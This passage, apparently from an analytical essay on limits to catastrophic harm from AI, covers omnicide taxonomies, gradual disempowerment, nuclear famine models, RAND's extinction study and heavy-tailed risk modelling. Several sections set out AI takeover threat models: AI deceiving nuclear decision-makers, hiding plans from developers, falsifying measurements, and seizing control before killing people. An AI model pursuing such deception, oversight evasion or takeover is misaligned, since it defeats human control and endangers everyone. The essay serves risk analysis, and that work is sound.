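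A sceptic can accept the thought experiment and still doubt its conclusion, because the people on the other planet would control their own electricity, whereas AI systems depend on their intended victims for power and repairs. Any human ally might also reveal the plan, as in the calculation for a group of conspirators, and an AI would have to keep its secret from developers who can read its records. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where AI has to act in the world, for example by limiting which machines and accounts it can use.

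These replies are convincing for an AI that starts with only an internet connection, but much less so for one that already runs factories and weapons, because it would need few human allies. The disagreement is therefore largely about what people will let AI control before they have good reason to trust it. RAND's study of extinction likewise treats control over physical systems as something an AI would need in addition to the ability to persuade or deceive people.

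### Who intends the harm

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways in which AI could lead to omnicide, the death of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. The five categories, including unintended deaths, range from outcomes that involve whole societies to ones that no human wants. An attack meant to kill only some people counts as intentional even if it kills nearly everyone.

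The paper illustrates the categories with stories. In several of them, by the time the killing starts, people can no longer stop it by refusing to cooperate. In the story about states, governments replace human soldiers, who might have hesitated or disobeyed, with drones programmed to attack whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. One automatic response sets off another, and the drones keep fighting as people die.

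In the story about companies, robotics firms come into conflict with their governments. Employees who disagree with their leaders resign, leaving only the most loyal, and one firm eventually releases a pathogen. Resigning is a common way to refuse, but it doesn't prevent harm if the company no longer needs the people who leave.

These stories are meant to show that omnicide is conceivable, and they include no estimate of its likelihood. Each depends on a long series of events. The company story, for example, requires robots that can mine, manufacture and reproduce without human workers by 2029. But the taxonomy shows that a survey of people's willingness to kill would miss part of the danger, since one of the five categories involves no intention to kill.

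### Killing and control

Karnofsky defines the defeat of humanity as a situation in which "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained." People stay alive in two of these three outcomes, so a ceiling on deaths does not limit loss of control.

Many regimes have established near-total control with few deaths. In February 1948, the Czechoslovak Communist Party took over a country of about 12 million people almost without bloodshed, and it ruled for 41 years. It later imprisoned and executed opponents, but it never relied on killing a large share of the population to stay in power. The number of deaths that February gave no indication of the takeover's scale.

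Controlling a large population mostly requires obedience, whereas killing one with conventional weapons requires many people willing to kill. People will obey if they expect to be caught and punished for resisting, but governments have needed large staffs to create that expectation. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or one for every 180, as well as a large network of informants.

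AI could do much of that watching without any robots. If people speak about 16,000 words a day, everything 16 million people say in a day comes to roughly 340 billion tokens. That is less than 2% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's models produced each day in late 2025. A government would still have to record the conversations and send someone to make arrests, but it would need far fewer people to listen.

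An AI system or a dictator that still needed engineers and other workers might control people rather than kill them, but only while that need lasted. The people under control could not stop any later killing, so ceilings that rely on their response would no longer hold.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also give up control without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

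Competition pushes firms and governments to hand work over to AI. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to automate falls behind its rivals. Each decision to hand over more work may be sensible for whoever makes it. The effects can also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on human workers have less reason to support policies that help workers, and can use their wealth to influence governments.

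Critch and Tsimerman take this idea to its extreme in a story of unintended omnicide. Robots become popular companions and then gain legal rights. They join the workforce, win elections and eventually outnumber human voters and consumers. Farming land becomes less profitable than covering it with solar panels, so the food supply shrinks. People protest, but by then they have no economic or political power, and most of them starve.

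Critics doubt that people would let matters go so far. Well-behaved AI systems could warn their users about what was happening and help them prevent it. People could also keep their votes and their shares in companies, and tax the wealth that machines produce. Retired people in most rich countries do little paid work, yet they remain politically powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, which would keep people involved in important decisions.

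Supporters of the theory can answer that a warning doesn't help if anyone who acts on it alone will lose out. A firm may know that automation is weakening its workers' political influence and still automate because its competitors will. No society has yet had to protect the interests of a whole population whose labour it didn't need. Pensioners are a less reassuring example than they seem, because they live among younger people who work, pay taxes and expect to retire themselves.

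The two sides disagree mainly about whether people could reverse the process once they disliked the results. People who delegate a task to AI keep control if they can take it back. Taking it back becomes harder when the staff who did the work have left and nobody else has learned to do it. Governments could preserve the option by keeping some trained people in essential services and regularly checking that they can run those services without AI. They would have to pay for this even while the AI worked well and the spending looked wasteful.

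## Existing arsenals and the question of extinction

Governments have kept some tasks for trained people, including the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control that decision. Almost everything else a nuclear war requires is already in place. Nine countries together own more than 12,000 warheads, along with missiles, submarines and aircraft to deliver them.

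Premise 2, that harm rises no faster than the supply of some input, fails for existing stockpiles such as nuclear arsenals, because one false report could set off ten warheads or a thousand. Roughly a third of the world's warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and the others are in storage or waiting for dismantlement. The total number of warheads still limits the number of explosions, and governments can raise or lower that limit by building or scrapping weapons. It is a much poorer guide to the number of deaths, because most of the victims might starve in countries where no bomb fell.

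### Deaths from blast and famine

The best-known estimates of the famine, from 2022, combine models of climate, crops and fisheries. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, and crops fail in the cold. Each country then feeds as many people as it can from what it still produces, and the rest starve. The table shows four of the modelled wars. A kilotonne is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.

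| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotonnes | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotonnes | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotonnes | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotonnes | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

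On these figures, a war with 250 Hiroshima-sized weapons would be a global catastrophe, but a war with 100 would not. Deaths reach the threshold of 800 million only because of famine, since the explosions kill less than half that many people even in the largest war.

Using every warhead in the world would directly kill more people than the largest war, but fewer per weapon, because the extra weapons would have fewer large cities left to hit. The largest war kills about 82,000 people per weapon. At that rate, 12,000 warheads would kill just under a billion.

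The famine estimates depend on human behaviour as well as the weather. They assume that countries stop trading food, eat their reserves in the first year and give people half of the grain that now feeds livestock. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none and gave people all of that grain, everyone could survive even the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, for which the estimate is 2.5 billion famine deaths. The estimates also leave out emergency food sources such as greenhouses and seaweed farming, which would reduce deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

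### The dispute over soot

Researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about how much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have mostly disputed it, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

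Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in their conclusion. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own harvests and so defeat itself. Ross also doesn't regard the civilian scientists as politically neutral, and accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. The laboratories' interest is a reason to check their work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke would rise.

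The physical evidence is limited. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) warns that past city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much of the rising soot rain would remove. Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further. That supports the mechanism, but those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in the table would produce 250 times as much.

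The National Academies committee ran no models and gave no death toll of its own. The largest war it proposed for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number assumed in the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths. The committee also judged that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. That is a good reason to use smaller numbers for a typical nuclear war, but a ceiling has to include every weapon that somebody could use.

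Even if the weapons laboratories are right about soot, nuclear war could still reach the threshold for a global catastrophe. In the famine model, ending the food trade leaves about 5% of people without enough food even when harvests are normal. That would be about 400 million people today, in addition to the 360 million killed directly in the largest war modeled. Governments could reduce the hunger by giving people grain that now feeds livestock. Neither figure includes deaths from fallout, which the National Academies also left out. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

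### How AI could affect a decision to launch

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, considers three ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*). A government might deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions. AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with messages that persuade them an enemy is about to attack or with false technical data. It might also gain unauthorised control of the weapons, most likely through computer systems while safeguards were weak.

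False data has already caused alarms without any AI. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers had a few minutes to check independent information from radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and they stood down. AI could weaken that protection if it corrupted several sources or if governments relied on it to decide faster. It could also strengthen the protection by recognising a false alarm sooner.

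All of this concerns the chance of a nuclear war. The severity of such a war depends mainly on the size of the arsenals, the choice of targets and the response to famine. AI can therefore make the largest losses more likely without raising the ceiling on harm.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered to wipe out. To test this, the researchers put their scepticism aside and tried to work out how AI could cause extinction. They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only complete extinction. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, since a scenario could be plausible without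 being conclusive.

Vermeer and colleagues first considered nuclear war and found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched every warhead in the world. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Even if AI aimed the warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Even the famine model, which comes from the more alarming side of the soot dispute, supports this conclusion. In its worst case, roughly a billion people are still alive and have enough food after two years. The cold would last about a decade, so more would die, but some countries, such as Australia, could still grow a lot of wheat.

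Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. If one killed 99.99% of humanity, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An attack would have to kill 99.99995% of 8 billion people to leave only 4,000. Epidemics also tend to leave some people uninfected. For a disease with an R0 of 3, the standard equation puts that share at 6% of the population, or nearly 500 million people.

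The RAND team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, and that AI could help them spread around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, as American Samoa did in 1918, and the attacker would have to find and kill them another way. That would take human helpers or capable robots, while the power stations and data centres that AI depends on were probably failing. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this case, and did not rule it out.

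The third case was deliberate global heating. Vermeer thinks humanity could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, could make the planet uninhabitable. As quoted by The Sociable, RAND's report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

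Premises 1 and 2 hold for these gases, because an attacker needs a physical input and the heating rises no faster than the supply. The ceiling is still too high to prevent extinction, since a large industry could produce the necessary amount. Preventing extinction therefore depends on premise 3, that defenders respond before the supply becomes large enough. A plant that made 1 million tonnes a year would take 300 years to produce 300 million tonnes, and thirty such plants would take ten years. Slow production offers less protection than usual, because the gases accumulate and closing the plants wouldn't remove what was already in the air.

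Atmospheric monitoring has detected a similar but much smaller release before. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-depleting chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The extra emissions had largely stopped by 2019. They amounted to about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than one part in 20,000 of the 300 million tonnes in RAND's scenario, so production on that scale would be far easier to notice. For the scenario to succeed, an AI would have to falsify the measurements, or governments would have to fail to act on them.

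### Combined attacks and unintended deaths

An attacker could combine several methods, so a limit on the harm each could do alone doesn't limit what they could do together. RAND's report notes that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. The survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

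A combination of catastrophes could still leave many people alive. If 20% of humanity survived a nuclear war and 1% of those people then survived a pathogen, 16 million would remain. The true number might be higher, because a remote island that escapes the war is also a good place to escape the disease. To cause extinction, the later attacks would have to target the survivors of the earlier ones.

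For that reason, Vermeer and colleagues conclude that none of their three cases would plausibly end in extinction unless somebody intended it. Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended omnicide doesn't depend on any of the methods that RAND examined. The review *Extinction of the human species*, which covers both natural and human causes, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out. It adds that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened today.

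### The four capabilities

RAND's report lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Access to the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.
4. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice what is happening.

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. But these requirements do not set a ceiling on deaths. An AI that lacked the third, for example, might kill billions of people before its power failed. The four are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI that was very good at deceiving people could use that skill to gain access to physical systems.

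Some attacks might not need every item on the list. A person who wanted to end humanity could give that objective to an obedient AI. An AI that used greenhouse gases might not need to survive without people either, because the gases would go on heating the planet after the computers had stopped. The Sociable's summary of the greenhouse gas case lists organising production, hiding it and intending extinction as requirements for the AI, but doesn't mention survival.

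Current systems fall well short of these requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing a loss of control, let alone extinction. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously without human direction. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous.

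He nevertheless opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. Smaller arsenals would reduce the maximum damage from a nuclear war, whether a person or a machine started it. Better surveillance would give defenders more time to respond.

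### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a reply a month later, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its first objection is that an AI much more intelligent than people would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. The RAND team had in effect tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than itself.

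The second objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later, if at all. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. The same share of humanity today would be about a million people, or one eight-hundredth of the death toll of a global catastrophe. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any pace. The Observatory suggests that it might also avoid resistance altogether by manipulating people's beliefs, and could hire people for any work it needed.

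The bombing of Rotterdam is a weak basis for estimating what share of a population must be killed to force a surrender. German troops had already overrun much of the country and threatened to bomb Utrecht next, so the Dutch were responding to an invading army, not only to the air raid. Over the following year, German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians, about seven times the share of the population that the Dutch lost at Rotterdam, and Britain did not surrender. But the argument doesn't depend on a fixed share, only on the weaker claim that conquerors usually win by destroying the ability or will to resist, and history gives plenty of support for that.

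The Observatory also finds the full RAND report more worrying than Vermeer's summary of it. The report treats two of the routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks, and its only reason for not considering them existential is that a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

Some readers who commented on the reply were not persuaded. One asked for a concrete example. Another argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics of RAND should start by naming a strategy that would work. The same commenter thought the point about control unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction, and losing control would not make nuclear weapons better at killing everyone. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order part of a population to kill the rest, or have a few people build weapons under a pretext,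 and has no need to hurry.

The commenters are right that nobody can assess an undescribed method or prepare a specific defence against it. This is also a problem for anyone who claims that harm has a ceiling, since the claim has to cover methods nobody has thought of. Even a careful list of ways to destroy a city from 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, because fission was not discovered until 1938. RAND's three cases are useful evidence about three methods, but they can't establish a general limit.

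The argument about control is easier to assess because it describes a mechanism. An AI that ruled the world could spend decades looking for isolated communities, which would largely remove the obstacle RAND found in the pathogen case. But the dispute then becomes whether AI could take control in the first place, which RAND's three cases were not designed to test.

### Two yardsticks

One commenter on the Observatory's reply suggests asking people to estimate the maximum number of humans an AI could kill. RAND investigated only whether an AI could kill all humans. The table also compares RAND's three cases with the lower threshold.

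| Case | Global catastrophe (at least 10% of people within five years) | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes, if soot causes a severe famine; close to the threshold even without it | Probably not, even with every warhead |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes, if a disease is deadly and contagious enough | Not ruled out, but the attacker would have to reach isolated survivors |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Yes, if production is large enough, though the deaths might come long after the release | Yes, if nobody stops the production in time |

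Nuclear war shows most clearly why the yardsticks need separate ceilings. In the worst case of the famine model, 5.3 billion people starve even if the limit that RAND found holds. Similarly, a pathogen that left 800,000 people alive would not cause extinction, but it would kill almost ten times as many people as a global catastrophe requires.

A ceiling below the lower threshold gives more protection, because an attack that can't kill 10% of people can't quickly kill all of them. It still wouldn't rule out a slow extinction. If an AI took control and prevented people from having children, humanity could die out within about a century without an attack ever killing a tenth of the population within five years.

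## How a ceiling enters a quantitative risk model

RAND looked for the worst that AI could do. Regulators and insurers also need an average, such as the deaths or dollar losses expected from a hazard in a year. Very rare disasters can make up most of that average, so a ceiling on the largest loss can change it greatly.

### An example with a heavy tail

Suppose that each harmful event of some kind kills at least 1,000 people, and that the chance of an event killing more than x people is

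(1,000 ÷ x)^0.5

Half of these events kill fewer than 4,000 people. About 3% kill more than a million, and one in 900 kills more than 800 million, the threshold for a global catastrophe. This distribution has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.5, and a lower exponent would make very large events more common.

When the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, because the largest events are so large that they outweigh their own rarity. A ceiling makes the average finite. In a capped distribution, the modeller counts every outcome above the ceiling C as a loss equal to C. For this tail, the average loss per event is then

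2 × √(1,000 × C) − 1,000

With a ceiling of one million deaths, events kill about 62,000 people on average. With a ceiling of eight billion, roughly the world's population, the average is about 5.7 million, or about 90 times as many. Half of the events kill fewer than 4,000 people in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at typical events would see no difference.

The ceiling matters this much only because the tail is so heavy. With a lighter tail, such as one with an exponent of 1.5, the average would be about 2,940 deaths under the lower ceiling and 3,000 under the higher one, so people who disagreed about the worst case would still expect almost the same average loss.

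### Where to put the limit

A modeller can cap any of the three factors in Anterola and colleagues' formula, N × P × h, or cap the total. Suppose that attackers make ten attempts a year (N), each with a 1% chance of success (P). With a ceiling of one million deaths per event, a successful attack kills an average of 62,000 people (h), so the expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 62,000, or about 6,200 deaths a year.

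Halving the number of attempts halves the expected toll, but the worst event still kills a million people. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on that risk. This evidence likewise can only bound how often attacks succeed, not how many people one would kill.

Another option is to limit exposure, the number of people or systems that one event can reach. Limiting exposure to 500,000 people halves the ceiling but reduces the expected toll by only 30%, to about 4,400 deaths a year, because most events would have killed far fewer than 500,000 people without the limit.

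Anterola and colleagues define "exposure" as how easily attackers can obtain an AI model. A model that anyone can use through an online service scores 1. A model with restricted access scores lower, and a downloadable model may score higher because users can remove its safeguards. In their illustrative calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. Reducing that harm below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

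Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks such as fraudulent emails, so restricting access would mostly prevent many small losses. Restricting access might not lower the largest possible loss, since one capable attacker with access could be enough to cause it.

A modeller can also limit the total harm for the year, since no combination of events can kill more people than exist. Anterola and colleagues constrain the total more loosely, by choosing baseline figures for ten kinds of attack that add up to their estimate of the current cost of cybercrime, $500 billion a year. This keeps the model consistent with present losses but doesn't set a maximum.

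### Capping, truncating and transforming

Capping the example at one million deaths puts about 3% of events at exactly one million, and those events account for half of the average. A truncated distribution instead excludes events above the ceiling and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. Its average is about 32,000 deaths, roughly half the capped average.

The right method depends on what attackers do when they reach the limit. Suppose a group plans an attack with two million drones but can obtain only one million. If it attacks with those, the loss is at the ceiling, as in a capped distribution. If it gives up, there is no loss, and truncation is closer to the truth. But truncation doesn't change the number of events, so the modeller should also reduce the yearly number of attacks to account for abandoned attacks.

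Both methods give odd results when the ceiling is the whole human population. Capping the example at eight billion implies that one event in 2,800 kills every person on Earth, because the cap moves the probability of all the impossible death tolls above eight billion to that point. Truncation assigns extinction zero probability and puts the chance of killing more than 99% of people at only one in 560,000. Neither method accounts for how hard it would be to reach isolated survivors.

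Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, use a smoother method. They convert each death toll y into a new number with no upper limit:

φ(y) = L − H × log((H − y) ÷ (H − L))

Here L is the smallest toll they include, H is the world's population, and log is the natural logarithm. They fit a power law to the converted numbers and then reverse the conversion, which brings every result back below H. With a limit of eight billion, the formula turns one million deaths into 1,000,062, so it barely affects ordinary disasters. It turns four billion deaths into 5.5 billion, and 7.92 billion (99% of humanity) into 36.8 billion. The last few per cent of the population therefore take up most of the converted scale, and the method gives outcomes close to extinction a much lower probability than capping does.

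The table applies the three methods to the example. For the transformed distribution, the converted numbers follow the power law.

| Method | Average, ceiling of 1 million | Average, ceiling of 8 billion | Chance of killing over 99% of people, ceiling of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 62,000 | 5.7 million | 1 in 2,800 |
| Truncated | 32,000 | 2.8 million | 1 in 560,000 |
| Transformed | 55,000 | 5.0 million | 1 in 6,100 |

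The three methods give average losses that differ by at most a factor of two, while moving the ceiling changes those averages about 90-fold, so the choice of ceiling affects average losses far more than the choice of method. The method matters a great deal for estimating the risk of extinction, but none of the three can replace an argument about survivors.

### What the historical record can show

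Cirillo and Taleb applied their method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll is 4.9 million, but the median is 76,000. Among epidemics that killed more than 200,000, the recorded average is 13.9 million, while the fitted model gives an average of 20.1 million. They call the model's figure the "shadow mean" because it includes disasters that could happen but are missing from a short record. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the same method to wars. At its lowest thresholds, the shadow mean is almost three times the recorded average.

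The fitted exponent for epidemics is about 0.62, close to the 0.5 in the example, but it is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7 within two standard errors. The ceiling determines most of the average at the bottom of that range and hardly matters at the top. Cirillo and Taleb also tested the effect of errors in the historical death tolls by randomly changing each one by up to 20%, 10,000 times. The exponent consistently stayed below 1, but this test does not address the shortage of large epidemics.

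*Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) criticises the conversion because the formula and the power law together determine the shape of the tail near the limit, and other conversions produce different averages. This objection is fair, because nothing about how epidemics spread or end leads to that formula. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) questions the power law as well. It proposes a log-normal distribution, whose tail is also long but thins out faster, so the average is finite even without a ceiling.

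A longer record would help in estimating the exponent but would help little in estimating the ceiling. As Cirillo and Taleb point out, tails with and without a distant limit look the same until an event comes close to it. If 72 events were drawn from the example with a ceiling of eight billion, there would be an 80% chance that none killed more than 100 million people. The record would then look the same as if the ceiling were 100 million. But with that lower ceiling, the average would be about 630,000 deaths instead of 5.7 million.

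The world's population is the only ceiling on deaths that needs no further argument, and it is ten times the threshold for a global catastrophe. Anyone who uses a lower ceiling in a model has to justify it with evidence from outside the record, such as the number of drones factories can build.

### Doubt about the ceiling

Suppose the evidence for a ceiling of one million deaths is good but not perfect. A modeller is 99% sure of it, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the only limit is the world's population. The average loss per event is then

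0.99 × 62,000 + 0.01 × 5.7 million ≈ 118,000

One per cent of doubt therefore nearly doubles the average.

| Chance that the lower ceiling is wrong | Average deaths per event |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 68,000 |
| 1% | 118,000 |
| 10% | 622,000 |

Doubt about the ceiling has an even larger effect on the chance of a global catastrophe. If the lower ceiling holds, that chance is zero. A 1% chance that the ceiling is wrong raises it to about one in 89,000 per event. Because all of that risk comes from the possibility that the ceiling is wrong, a more precise model of events below a million deaths would not improve the estimate.

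Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument implies that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument contains a mistake can be much larger than the probability it gives for the disaster. Dam engineers faced the same problem when storms exceeded their estimates of maximum rainfall.

The modeller has to calculate the average loss for each possible ceiling and then combine the results. Averaging the two ceilings first would give a single ceiling of about 81 million deaths, which nobody believes is correct, and an average loss of about 570,000, which is almost five times too high.

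Evidence can slowly reduce doubt about a ceiling. Suppose researchers observed 72 events and none killed more than a million people. If larger events would have appeared whenever they were possible, this would cut a 1% doubt about a ceiling of one million deaths to about 0.1%. A single event that killed two million would refute that ceiling. There is no comparable record of AI-enabled disasters, so confidence in a ceiling has to come from understanding what limits the damage.

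### Ceilings that change with time

Erosion turns the fixed ceiling C into a ceiling C(t), which depends on the date. For weapons that work only once, such as the small drones discussed earlier, a simple version is

C(t) = k × X(t + T)

k is the most damage that one unit can do, and T is the time defenders need to respond. X is the number of units the attacker could control by the end of that time. If an attacker could kill one million people with today's stock and the stock doubles every year, a response time of one year raises the present ceiling to two million deaths.

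The table shows how the ceiling and the average change if the stock doubles every year and defenders respond immediately.

| Years from now | Ceiling on deaths | Average deaths per event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 62,000 |
| 5 | 32 million | 357,000 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 2 million |

The ceiling passes the threshold for a global catastrophe after about nine and a half years. The average loss grows more slowly than the ceiling, at about 41% a year, because most events remain far below it. A regulator who watched only average losses might miss how quickly the worst case was growing.

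Governments could track the ceiling by counting equipment. Factory output and stocks of parts show how many drones an attacker could obtain. A count of robots able to do general physical work would show how close machines are to replacing soldiers and maintenance crews. These counts have to be recent. If a stock doubled every four months and officials published a figure once a year, the true number could reach eight times the published one before the next figure appeared.

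Anterola and colleagues suggest watching several trends in biology, including laboratory automation driven by AI agents, access to cloud laboratories, automated DNA synthesis and better software for biological design. They cite a system in which AI designed small antibodies that worked in laboratory tests, and another that uses smart glasses to guide laboratory workers. They conclude that physical barriers are weakening faster than a fixed model would imply, although none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete attack.

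A modeller has to decide which part of the formula each trend affects. Laboratory automation raises the chance of success, P, and can also raise the ceiling for weapons that don't spread between people. Better design software could raise the harm per success, h. A single "biological risk" indicator would mix up these effects.

Some ceilings could disappear suddenly. If attackers who are now limited to weapons that don't spread gained access to one that does, the ceiling could jump from a million deaths to the whole population. Suppose the chance of such a jump is 1% a year. After ten years, the chance that it has happened is 9.6%, and the average loss per event has risen from 62,000 deaths to about 600,000. Counting a stock would not reveal the jump, because the stock might not have changed.

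### How current AI risk models treat severity

The most detailed published method for estimating AI risk comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, meaning who attacks whom and how.
2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
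4. Choose measurable signs of AI capability, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how an AI with each score would change each part.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For the fifth step, experts make individual estimates, discuss them and revise them. They give a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and say how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. A computer then draws thousands of random values from curves fitted to these answers, which produces a range for the total risk.

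For numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and amounts of damage, the method uses a curve called a PERT distribution. It has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and its average is

(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

The model therefore has a ceiling, b, but the software sets it to whatever value best fits the experts' stated range, not to a physical limit.

When the true tail is heavy, fitting a PERT curve can add a ceiling that the expert never proposed, as the worked example shows. An expert who believed in the power law would say that 1,000 deaths is the most likely toll and that 95% of events kill fewer than 400,000 people. A PERT curve that starts at 1,000 and matches both answers ends at about 890,000 deaths. It gives larger events zero probability, although the expert believes that more than 3% of events exceed that number. The curve's average is about 150,000 deaths, compared with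 5.7 million for the power law capped at the world's population.

Murray and colleagues use these curves to represent the experts' uncertainty about average damage, not the variation between individual attacks. A rare disaster therefore affects the result only if the experts allow for it when they estimate the average. Murray and colleagues say that this probably underestimates the total risk where tails are heavy, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

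In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a powerful state conducting espionage. The nine also include sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and ransomware attacks on small and large companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. For simplicity, the models express all harm in dollars, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure could kill people.

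In these models, AI can change the damage per successful attack, which Anterola and colleagues hold fixed in their central calculations. Damage, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success all contribute to the increase in risk, and none is the main cause across all nine models. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact figures to make decisions.

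The estimates are particularly weak for large losses because a language model produced most of them. Nine human experts assessed one of the risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Where they could compare the two, the simulated experts closely matched the humans on probabilities but gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as damage. The human experts also allowed for more extreme outcomes as they considered more capable AI, while the simulated experts showed no such clear pattern. A risk model that relies on simulated experts may therefore leave out the events for which a ceiling matters most.

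Murray and colleagues say damage per attack is likely to be heavy-tailed, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount rather than the expected harm. That probability would also be more useful in any debate about ceilings. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand thefts of $1 million each or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion, and a government would prepare for these very differently.

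### Biology without a severity estimate

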